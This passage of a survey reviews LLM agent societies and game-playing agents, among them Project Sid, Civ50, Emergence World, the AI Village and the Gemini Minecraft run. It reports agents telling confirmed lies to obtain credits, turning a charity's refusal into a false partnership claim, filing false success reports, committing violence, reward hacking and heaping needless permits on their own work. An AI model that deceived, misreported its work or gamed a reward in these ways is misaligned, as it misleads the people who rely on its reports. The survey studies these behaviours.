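Before the vote, villagers paid about 20% in tax, whichever side the influencers were on. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the villagers changed the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect. Altera ran each version four times. In another set of runs, it let the agents argue and vote but kept the old constitution in force. Payments did not change, which shows that campaigning affected them only when it changed the law.

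Altera, not the villagers, wrote the first constitution and designed the voting system, the timetable and the influencers. The description of one anti-tax influencer included the opinion that the rate should be around 5–10%, which is the range the villagers adopted. The experiment shows that a few persistent agents can shift a group's vote and that the group will then obey the result. It provides little evidence about whether agents would set up a government by themselves, and Altera agreed that real progress would require agents to develop and write down their own rules.

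Villagers paid the tax although nobody enforced it. Altera had left out police to keep the experiment simpler. Their compliance is less impressive than it would be in a human village, because a language model usually follows a rule it is shown.

### Memes and a planted religion

Altera's largest analysed run had 500 agents and lasted two and a half hours. About 200 lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside between them. All had randomly generated personalities except 20 priests, who started in the town of Meadowbrook with instructions to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

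To study culture, Altera had a language model summarise the agents' goals and pick out common themes, such as dancing, meditation and looking after the environment. It called these themes memes and counted how often each appeared. Town dwellers produced more memes per agent than country dwellers, who had fewer neighbours to talk to. Environmental themes were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. This difference could be local culture, but it could also be chance, since each town had only about 33 agents and Altera drew their personalities at random. The model's list of memes also included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", its name for a fault in which agents relied too much on oak logs.

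Altera used keywords to identify religious converts. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

The measure is very weak. An agent that told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one that planned a pasta dinner would count as a partial convert. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall even if agents changed their minds. The run does show that a phrase can spread widely through a population of agents, much as news of the party did in Smallville.

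Altera also tried running more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded the Minecraft server and agents occasionally stopped responding. The well-known figure of a thousand agents comes from these runs, while the results on culture come from the single run with 500. *Project Sid* contains no measurements of the trade and bribery described elsewhere. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes markets that used emeralds as money and citizens who took up bribery. In the launch video, the most active trader was a priest who paid others to convert.

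The technical report acknowledges that the agents could not see, which made them poor at navigating and at building together. They also lacked strong drives of their own, such as curiosity or a will to survive. Altera accepted that, because the agents' underlying model was trained on human writing, they could not show how a society first invents democracy or money.

### What became of Altera

Altera predicted that as its agents improved, their civilization would pass a threshold and become "self-improving". The company changed its name to Fundamental Research Labs and began making office software before finding out whether this would happen.

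Yang told BBC Science Focus that Project Sid had not led to a product people wanted. When the company let the public onto its servers, the agents often ignored requests and pursued their own plans. Groups of agents also fell into endless rounds of polite agreement or chased goals they could not reach, and Yang's team had to add ways to break these loops to keep the society from collapsing.

The company did carry some lessons over. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software, its agent completed about 50% of tasks, while most others completed 20–25%. Its main product became Shortcut, an agent that works in Excel, followed by a desktop assistant called Fairies. Yang still hoped to build digital humans one day but doubted it would make much money. Customers wanted agents that did as they were told, nearly the opposite of what Project Sid was meant to create.

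### Fifty agents and not enough food

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, a similar experiment run two years after Project Sid with much stronger models. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, ran it with Olam Labs, which builds environments for groups of agents. They put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours with one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." The agents played through tools based on Mineflayer and had a directory of names, private messages and a shared computer for files. Nobody gave them roles, laws or a voting system.

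The agents spread out and cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. One agent, Ada, became the leader simply because its name came first in the directory and the others messaged it for approval. Ada wrote a settlement plan listing chests, crops, shelters and who was responsible for what.

When night fell, monsters killed one agent as it fled from a coal mine and another as it carried fertiliser to the farm. Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths came in the first 20 minutes. The agents became much more careful, gave up many of their early projects and spent later nights crowded in shelters.

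Food was short from early on. Ada's first plan listed only six confirmed wheat plants for 50 agents. An agent called Ines took charge of rationing and kept a file of who was hungry and who had eaten. About an hour into the run, Ines approved the withdrawal of a single cooked fish for an agent close to starving. The agents then introduced written rules, permits and appointed posts. According to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), four agents spent 11 minutes deciding which single agent should be allowed to spread bone meal, a fertiliser, on one wheat field. After the third night, Ada told the colony to stop optional digging and distant scouting: "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks."

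The agents sent about 5,900 messages in total, or 39 an hour each. By comparison, Faldor and colleagues' four Gemini agents, which killed the Ender Dragon, sent about two an hour each and kept playing despite dying 605 times.

### Why stronger models did not build a thriving society

The deaths and the food shortage came before the rules, which were a response to them. This order suggests that the "paralyzing bureaucracy" blamed in the headline of Tyson's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* (2026) is at most half the explanation. When 50 hungry agents share a few chests, they need a way to prevent two of them from claiming the same loaf. The rules may have prolonged the shortage, though, because agents waiting in a shelter for permission were not planting wheat.

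The agents' caution about death is harder to defend, because a dead agent came back to life and lost only what it had been carrying. In the standard game it would also return with a full hunger bar, so a starving agent carrying nothing had little to lose by dying. The agents nevertheless treated death much as people would. Their shared computer logged a new line every time someone died, which kept the danger visible to them. Some of Yuan and colleagues' OpenKAGE agents may have become too cautious in the same way.

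The colony got better at surviving, with 12 deaths in the last 160 minutes. But its goal was to thrive, and the agents had no agreed way to tell whether they were doing so. An agent trying to build a civilization can write another rule and count that as progress, which is harder to do when the goal is easy to check, such as killing a dragon.

These results don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol was worse at this than GPT-4o. Altera wrote in its introductory post that it had also used trade, health and technological progress to measure how its societies were doing, but *Project Sid* gives no such results for the villages. Its experiments looked for roles, obedience to rules and the spread of ideas, mostly in runs of 20 minutes. Many of the agents started with supplies, and the generic example in the 500-agent run began with 16 diamonds. By the measures in those experiments, Civ50 was a success. It had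 a leader, a ration clerk and a fertiliser operator, and its agents drew up the rules themselves. They didn't invent these from scratch, since ration books and permits are familiar from human history, but they went further than Altera's villagers, who voted on a constitution somebody else had written. Civ50's agents still went hungry, so roles and rules are poor evidence that a society is doing well.

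The number of agents may also have been a problem. Fifty players in one place quickly use up nearby trees and animals, and each extra agent needs food and coordination. Park and colleagues noticed in 2023 that training agents to follow instructions seemed to make them too polite and too cooperative, which might help explain why so many of the Civ50 agents deferred to whoever was first on a list.

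These explanations are guesses until someone varies the conditions. Civ50 was one run with no comparison group, so it shows that such a colony can end up this way, but not how often or why. If the first night had gone better, the agents might never have become so timid. Y Combinator has since started a colony of 25 agents on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Because it changed both the number of agents and the model, a better result would not show which change was responsible.

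### Running the same society more than once

A few projects have run the same society repeatedly or under different conditions. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran one world of 50 agents ten times from the same start, for about 700 simulated hours each time. The researchers saved complete copies of the agents during each run and tested the copies separately so that the questions could not influence the society. They found social structure that reappeared from run to run.

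*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, varying only the model. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed energy to stay alive, could propose and vote on laws, and had rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. The last column of the table counts false statements that the researchers confirmed from the town's records.

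| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | extreme | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | extreme | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | low | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | medium | 15 | 12 |

The Grok town died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents must have died by running out of energy, since the only other way to die was by a vote and they never cast one. The Claude town was peaceful and passed many laws, with 98% of votes in favour. But its agents told more confirmed lies than those in any other town, usually by claiming to have no credits left and begging for some when the records showed they still had credits.

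The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw the same broad outcome, though the numbers varied. They used cheaper models and warn against reading the results as a ranking. But the results do show that the backbone model can determine whether a society survives, so it is risky to generalize about agent societies from Altera's results with GPT-4o or Civ50's with GPT-6.1 Sol.

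Grok agents also broke the rules on theft, violence or arson less often when they lived with other models. These violations made up 4.6% of agents' actions in the Grok town and 0.4% of Grok agents' actions in the mixed town.

The most telling result for open-ended learning is that the towns made many rules but gained almost no new abilities. Agents could write a new tool as a program, and if the town approved it, everyone could use it from then on, so the approved tools formed a shared skill library. Across all five towns, agents added two tools in 15 days and used them nine times in total. In the same period, the Claude town wrote 32 new articles for its constitution.

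*TerraLingua* (2026) built a world to let culture accumulate. Its agents talk, compete for limited resources, reproduce, and leave behind written works that later agents can find. Kozobarich recounts in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that these works helped preserve knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them. When the researchers encouraged agents to be more creative, the agents produced more at first, but they neglected to gather resources and the society became less stable. The maths libraries that nobody reused had a similar weakness, since getting later agents to use knowledge is much harder than storing it.

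### False beliefs that last

Kozobarich's main subject is the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest runs outside any game. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day, each with its own computer, on goals such as raising money for charity. It shows what happens to made-up details, like Altera's imaginary bagel, when agents work together for months.

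In one project, the agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents took this as a sign of interest and saved it in their memories to mention in future messages. The claim grew as they repeated it, until they told people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

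Summaries make such errors hard to remove. Agents in the Village regularly condense their memories, and they tend to lose the doubts about a conclusion before they lose the conclusion itself. An agent then starts its next session treating the conclusion as fact. When other agents repeat it, their agreement looks like further evidence. On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document that one of them had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents concluded that the people were denying the truth, and recorded the incident that way in the Village's history.

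PIANO's controller would not have prevented either case. It makes an agent's words match its own decisions, but an agent that wrongly believes it has a partnership with Heifer will speak and act consistently with that belief. Catching the mistake requires comparing the belief with the world, as Altera's action-awareness module does for a single agent's actions.

Minecraft makes the comparison fairly easy, because an agent's inventory shows whether it has a loaf of bread. Civ50's agents worked this out themselves. Ada's food instructions required them to check the recipient's inventory and confirm that the recipient had eaten before marking a ration as served. This kept the ration file accurate but required even more messages.

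## Can general-purpose agents now finish Minecraft?

Four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in the same year that Civ50's fifty agents had trouble feeding themselves. Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that the four agents had started with nothing in a randomly generated world and killed the Ender Dragon. MineDojo had called this a moonshot goal in 2022. The Gemini agents played by writing programs, as Voyager did, so they never had to look at the screen. Agents that play by sight, with a mouse and keyboard, are still far from killing the dragon.

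### Four agents with one paragraph about the game

Each player was a copy of a general-purpose coding agent, with the tools it uses for software work. In a single paragraph, Faldor and colleagues told the players to defeat the dragon by any means that survival mode allows and to share the work as they saw fit. They also gave the players instructions that would suit any job, which were to check the result of every action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory, and report honestly. The researchers set the game to Easy and disabled cheat commands. They could stop the run at any time but never intervened. A fifth agent, the Observer, compared the players' claims with the game's records and looked for cheating, but found none.

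The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. It spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program while the game continued.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute, and the agents soon settled on roles. An agent called gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, and bulicame dug for diamonds. janesick smelted iron and made tools while auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. auratian's discovery of 55 blocks of lava in a village helped, because lava is the raw material for the portal's obsidian frame. The team lit the portal after 1 hour 42 minutes.

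The next stage was much slower. The team needed pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport toward anyone who looks at them. Three of the agents built shelters two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and attacked from inside. Five and a half hours into the run, the team had 15 pearls. Getting blaze powder home took more than six hours. janesick burned to death while carrying 12 portions of it, and a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items.

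janesick then located the stronghold by geometry. It threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. The answer was 1.3 km from the village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

On the way there, auratian drowned with all twelve eyes in its inventory. auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the minute they would vanish. bulicame picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare, and the team opened the portal to the End 13 hours 17 minutes into the run.

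### Learning to fight the dragon

The End took as long as everything before it, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times there. Between attempts, they used Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and wrote rules for one another, such as approaching only when it perches. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes. They respawned in their beds, and the game unloaded the empty End and reset the dragon.

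About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the ten crystals on the pillars kept healing the dragon. Any written guide to the fight explains this, and Gemini 4 Argon had almost certainly read several. Yet the team fought for more than seven hours before it had a plan for the crystals, so knowing a fact from training evidently didn't ensure that an agent would use it when it was needed.

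auratian also worked out that nobody needed a pickaxe to reach the crystals. An agent could climb by stacking dirt beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. Destroying all ten took four hours and 40 minutes, and gyldenia destroyed six of them. Thirty-nine minutes after the last crystal fell, bulicame killed the dragon with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

The whole run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and died 605 times. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the model calls up to the win would have cost a customer about $520 at an introductory price, or twice that at the standard price. Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the main story, though the fastest speedrunner on a random world took less than seven minutes.

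### What the team stored and shared

The agents reused a lot of their own code. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later wrote programs containing a function with the fix, 655 programs in total. More than half of all the programs referred to another function, which stopped leftover code from interfering after a program timed out.

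In total, the agents carried 42 such functions over from one program to the next. Most of the examples Faldor and colleagues give are small utilities for staying afloat, walking for a set time or counting items. They dealt with problems that came up in almost every program, which is probably why the agents reused them much more than OpenKAGE's agents reused theirs.

The team also caught some of its own false reports. After janesick burned to death, it took one second to announce that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Another agent, gyldenia, noticed the contradiction within three minutes. In Altera's society, a claim like that could have spread from one agent's memory to the next. Another time, auratian's program reported a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later.

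### How the run compares with Voyager

| | Voyager (2023) | Gemini 4 Argon team (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | JavaScript through Mineflayer | JavaScript through Mineflayer |
| Overall goal, set by people | Discover as many diverse things as possible | Defeat the Ender Dragon |
| Choice of next task | A separate curriculum prompt | The players, as they went along |
| Ready-made functions | `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and others | None beyond Mineflayer and its pathfinding add-on |
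| Stored knowledge | A skill library with its own search | Notes and functions that the agents organised themselves |
| Checking | A separate critic prompt | The players checked themselves and one another |
| After a death | Kept its items | Dropped its items |
| Players | One | Four |

Some of Voyager's design survives in the newer agents' general instructions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues built a critic and a library as separate software components. By 2026, Faldor and colleagues could instead use a prompt to ask the agents to verify their results and build reusable tools. They also asked the agents to try each new tool on a short task before trusting it, which might have caught the fault in Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks`.

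The Gemini run had no real counterpart to the automatic curriculum. The agents chose their own steps, but always toward a goal that people had set, so the run is only weak evidence about open-ended learning.

We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable than GPT-4, but it also had three teammates and much more time. Its four players wrote about 700 programs each, while Voyager's main runs stopped after 160 rounds of coding. Each setup was easier in some ways. Gemini 4 Argon played on easy mode, which weakens monsters and doesn't let hunger kill a player, while Voyager kept its belongings when it died and could use commands to escape when stuck. A fair test would put Gemini 4 Argon alone in Voyager's setting, or run Voyager's scaffold on the newer model.

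Faldor and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty, so a team isn't essential. However, that agent had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Another project used a planner and an action-selection model, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for speedrunning. The Gemini run stands out because nobody gave the agents a favourable world or tools made for the game.

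It was also the first launch that Faldor and colleagues tried, and the only one they describe. They are therefore unlikely to have picked one lucky run out of many, but a single run doesn't show how often such a team would succeed. They also didn't repeat the run without the shared memory, so it's unclear whether the stored lessons were necessary or merely useful.

### How much help did models need with Pokémon?

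Pokémon provides a longer record of how much scaffolding models need as they improve. Since early 2025, people have had successive Claude, Gemini and GPT models play the early Pokémon games, in which the player explores a map, solves puzzles and trains creatures to fight. David Hershey of Anthropic told Engadget that he started the Claude project to see how the model handled work "over a very long period of time" (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*).

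| Date | Model | Game | Help from the scaffold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Overlay on the screen, data from the game's memory | Did not finish |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Data from the game's memory, stored map, helper for boulder puzzles | Finished in 406 hours |
| Around March 2026 | Gemini | Blue | No map or puzzle helper, but the model could write pathfinding programs | Finished |
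| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Marked walkable squares, tools to zoom in and save screenshots | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots, with no map or navigation aid | Finished |

The table suggests that models needed less help as they improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the overlay to interpret the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. About sixteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that the company's new model had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from raw screenshots.

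But these were single runs, and the scaffold kept changing along with the model. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto switches that it apparently couldn't see. A viewer who had followed the run disagreed, saying the model sometimes noticed the switch but dismissed it as floor decoration.

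Before Opus 4.7's run, Hershey added the zoom and screenshot tools, but the model could see the switches without zooming in. It could also press more buttons per turn than its predecessors, so its step count isn't comparable with theirs. Nobody ran the older models with the new scaffold, which no longer included some of the earlier help, such as a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play.

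Step counts from different projects are even harder to compare. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model took 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) questions whether different projects' step counts measure the same thing, since each project had its own scaffold and rules.

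Tests with a fixed scaffold confirm that the model matters. *Orak* (2025) ran many models on Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 scored 63.9 and GPT-4o scored 38.9, while GPT-4o-mini and all six small open models scored zero. The smallest models were too weak to benefit from added planning and reflection, and a Llama model with three billion parameters still scored zero.

Karten and colleagues had agents play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym leader, the game's first major opponent. In the contest they ran in 2025, no model made real progress without an elaborate scaffold. With the researchers' own scaffold, which included pathfinding and separate agents for battles and puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes and a top speedrunner 18 minutes. Ordinary coding agents, such as Claude Code, lost track of what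 they were doing over the thousands of decisions the game requires.

A detailed scaffold can still get a model with narrow abilities through a game. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that a system without a language model of its own finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of choices, with Claude Opus 5 helping when it got stuck. It is hard to tell how much each part of such a system contributed to the result.

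### What memorised walkthroughs were worth

Newer models may also have needed less help because they had learned more about the game in training. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says the first Gemini run got further than Claude 3.5 because Gemini had learned in training that the way out of one city was past a tree on the east side. Later Claude models had learned this too.

In July 2026, the blogger qingze tested Fable 5 on Pokémon in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The scaffold gave the model only a screenshot and its own notes each turn, with one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes. The prompt told the model not to rely on memories of the game. Fable 5 reached the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. But its notes mentioned a parcel 141 turns before the game introduced it, along with the city to visit and the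 person to ask.

The blogger then used the same model and scaffold on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, which was probably missing from the training data. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that in 2,000 turns Fable 5 got through what a human would play in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with about two and a half to three hours' worth in the same number of turns of FireRed. In the newer game, the model described itself as blocked 3.4 times as often and repeated conversations nearly six times as often. It walked past a building it needed, and five hours later it couldn't work out where it was.

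The unfamiliar game also had harder maps, and each game was run only once, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to memory. Still, Fable 5 did learn in the unfamiliar game. It worked out which colour of water it could cross, and after losing to a rival, it wrote down a plan, trained its team and won the rematch. It was much worse at turning what it saw into a map. It tried to invent a written notation for one but still got lost.

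The notes have improved with the models. qingze cites an Anthropic account of two Claude models after each had taken 14,000 steps in Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files neatly organized into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges. In Slay the Spire, a card game, persistent memory improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, according to Anthropic. So the better models needed fewer maps and puzzle helpers but gained more from being able to store what they learned.

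### Playing Minecraft from the screen

Fable 5 succeeded with screenshots in Pokémon, but it might not be able to play Minecraft the same way. Pokémon mostly waits for the player, while Minecraft monsters attack even if the player is still deciding what to do. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that Julian Togelius, a game researcher at New York University, called real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode" when commenting on SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games. Researchers who have tried this in Minecraft usually train a neural network for the task instead of using a chatbot.

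VPT (Baker et al., 2022) learned from videos of people playing. Online videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the controls from the picture. That network then labelled a much larger collection of online videos, which VPT learned to imitate. Imitation alone taught it to make planks and crafting tables. After further training with rewards for items along the tech tree, it made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games.

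DreamerV3, whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds without any human examples. It learned a world model, a neural network that predicts what the game will do next, and practised inside those predictions as well as in the real game. It received rewards for intermediate steps. According to Scientific American, its developers reset the game every 30 minutes so it would learn general rules rather than one particular landscape. It needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

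Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained on video without playing the real game (InfoQ, *Dreamer 4*, 2025). In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe how it learned a world model from recorded play and then practiced only inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. The method could matter more for robots than for games, because a robot that learns by trial and error can break things.

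Both Dreamers were trained to maximize rewards that people had written for a particular task. In July 2026, the robotics company Pantograph published Pan, a model that can take on a new task without a new reward. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) explains that the user shows Pan a picture of how the game should look when the task is done.

Pan learned to do this in two stages:

1. It watched videos with no record of the controls. For each stretch of video, the training method took a later frame and treated it as the goal that the player had been pursuing. Even a failed attempt at one thing thus became a successful example of whatever happened instead. From these examples, the model learned to estimate how likely a given picture was to come true later, and what the next frame would look like if the player were heading for it.
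2. It then trained on a smaller set of recordings that included the controls, and learned which actions would bring the goal closer.

Most of the data went into the first stage. Alex, one of the company's founders, wrote on a discussion site that Pan had learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video. The finished model has four billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models. It can fight monsters, look for particular objects, cross difficult terrain and build, including in kinds of places it has never seen. The results also include some reward hacking, in which a system meets the measure of success without doing what people wanted.

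The test goals included extending a stone wall, adding a wooden floor to a house, and harvesting and replanting crops. Voyager's curriculum excluded tasks like these because the agent couldn't see the result. Pan's goal is a picture, so it can compare its work with what the user asked for.

Pan can't use language yet, and it can act only in Minecraft. Alex also conceded that it was "a lot less consistent" than ordinary scripted game characters, although it could do many more kinds of things. Somebody still has to choose the picture. A single frame can show a finished wall quite well, but it's harder to see how one could guide an agent through the thirteen steps to the dragon, most of which look nothing like the last.

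## Did self-set curricula become a way to train models?

Pan needs a person to choose its goals. Voyager chose its own, but it used GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. Other researchers have tried to have a program or a model set tasks for an agent, then use the results of its attempts to update the agent's weights.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores are all the same and the agent learns nothing, so the most useful tasks are those it can do some of the time.

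Many tasks are at the right level of difficulty but aren't worth learning. A household robot could practise slightly different arrangements of the same cutlery indefinitely. An automatic curriculum therefore has to judge a task's value as well as its difficulty.

### Obstacle courses that grow with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, dealt mainly with difficulty. Their algorithm, POET, invents two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated walker with two legs. Each course has a small neural network of its own, which controls the walker there. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

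1. It copies courses on which the walker does well and randomly changes their gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones.
2. It trains each network further on its own course.
3. It tries the networks on one another's courses. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, it takes over.

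To solve a course, a walker had to reach the end with a score of at least 230. The lower limit of 50 excluded courses that were much too hard, but the upper limit was high enough to include some that the walker could already solve.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues tested whether this gradual approach was necessary by training new networks from scratch on three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved. The best scores in five tries were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost nothing for standing still. A simpler curriculum that built up step by step toward a chosen course also failed on the hardest courses. POET succeeded partly because a network trained on one kind of course sometimes had the skill that another course needed.

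POET could vary only five features of a course, such as the width of its gaps, and people had set a maximum for each. It could not add new kinds of obstacles, such as doors.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Pointless tasks become a serious problem when agents have more tasks to choose from. Researchers had tried to define novelty with formulas, but agents often satisfied them with trivial variations. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, reasoning that such models learn from text in which people write a great deal about what interests and bores them.

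OMNI tested the idea in Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game that Mars later modified. It mixed 15 tasks from the game's tech tree with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate at a task has recently changed. GPT-3 then labels other tasks interesting or boring based on what the agent can already do. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent almost never practises it.

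| How the next task was chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interestingness | 14 | 82 |

Choosing tasks at random wasted most of the training on impossible ones, much as a random curriculum had severely limited Voyager. Choosing them by learning progress solved that problem but still spent time on tasks that differed only in how much wood to collect. When GPT-3 labeled which tasks were interesting, the agent learned more of both the interesting and the boring tasks, probably because making better tools involves collecting plenty of wood anyway.

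GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as perfect ones, but the boring tasks were easy to recognise. OMNI also did better than the alternatives when Zhang and colleagues used reworded duplicates and combinations of two tasks as the boring ones. Recognising any of these boring tasks did not require the kind of judgement needed to choose a research project.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list of tasks with tasks that a language model invents. The model describes a task for a simulated robot, then writes Python code for the surroundings, the reward and a test of success. The system compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. Otherwise, the robot trains on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the model can revise the code, for example by removing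 obstacles.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then generated a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The robot learned 16 tasks in the run and failed six. A longer run of 200 rounds produced a much wider variety of tasks, but it involved no training because Faldor, Cully and colleagues assumed that the robot would succeed at each one.

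The tests of success were a weak point. When 50 people judged the robot's attempts, they agreed with the tests only 72.7% of the time. If a test wrongly passed an attempt, the failed task could enter the archive as a foundation for harder ones. Voyager's skill library had the same risk.

OMNI-EPIC also trained a separate network for each task, so its growing collection of networks resembled Voyager's library more than a single agent becoming more capable. Faldor, Cully and colleagues had no evidence that the networks could do anything beyond their own tasks.

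### A model that writes its own puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write coding puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Since Python can run the program, nobody has to write an answer key. The training software rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different results when run twice.

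The model also earns a reward for choosing puzzles of a suitable difficulty. The solver attempts each puzzle several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward for the puzzle is:

- r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − s otherwise

A puzzle earns 0 if the solver always or never gets it right. A puzzle with a solve rate of 0.25 earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Almost impossible puzzles get a low average reward, even though the formula appears to favour them, because the solver will usually fail every one of a handful of attempts, which makes the reward zero. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, a puzzle with a 5% chance of success has an average reward of 0.29, while the highest possible average, 0.65, comes at a chance of about 26%.

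The table shows the average of each model's coding and mathematics scores, on benchmarks that people had written.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model, which had trained on human-selected problems. The Qwen model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The "zero" in the title refers only to the puzzles, because all four models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. The larger Qwen models gained more than the smallest, which stopped improving at the puzzles themselves after about 200 training steps while the larger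 ones kept improving.

An ablation suggests that variety in the puzzles contributed more to the gains than the reward for difficulty did. On a general-purpose Qwen model, the full method scored 46.8. The score fell by 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles, not to write them, and by 3.0 points when they stopped showing it its earlier puzzles with a request for something different.

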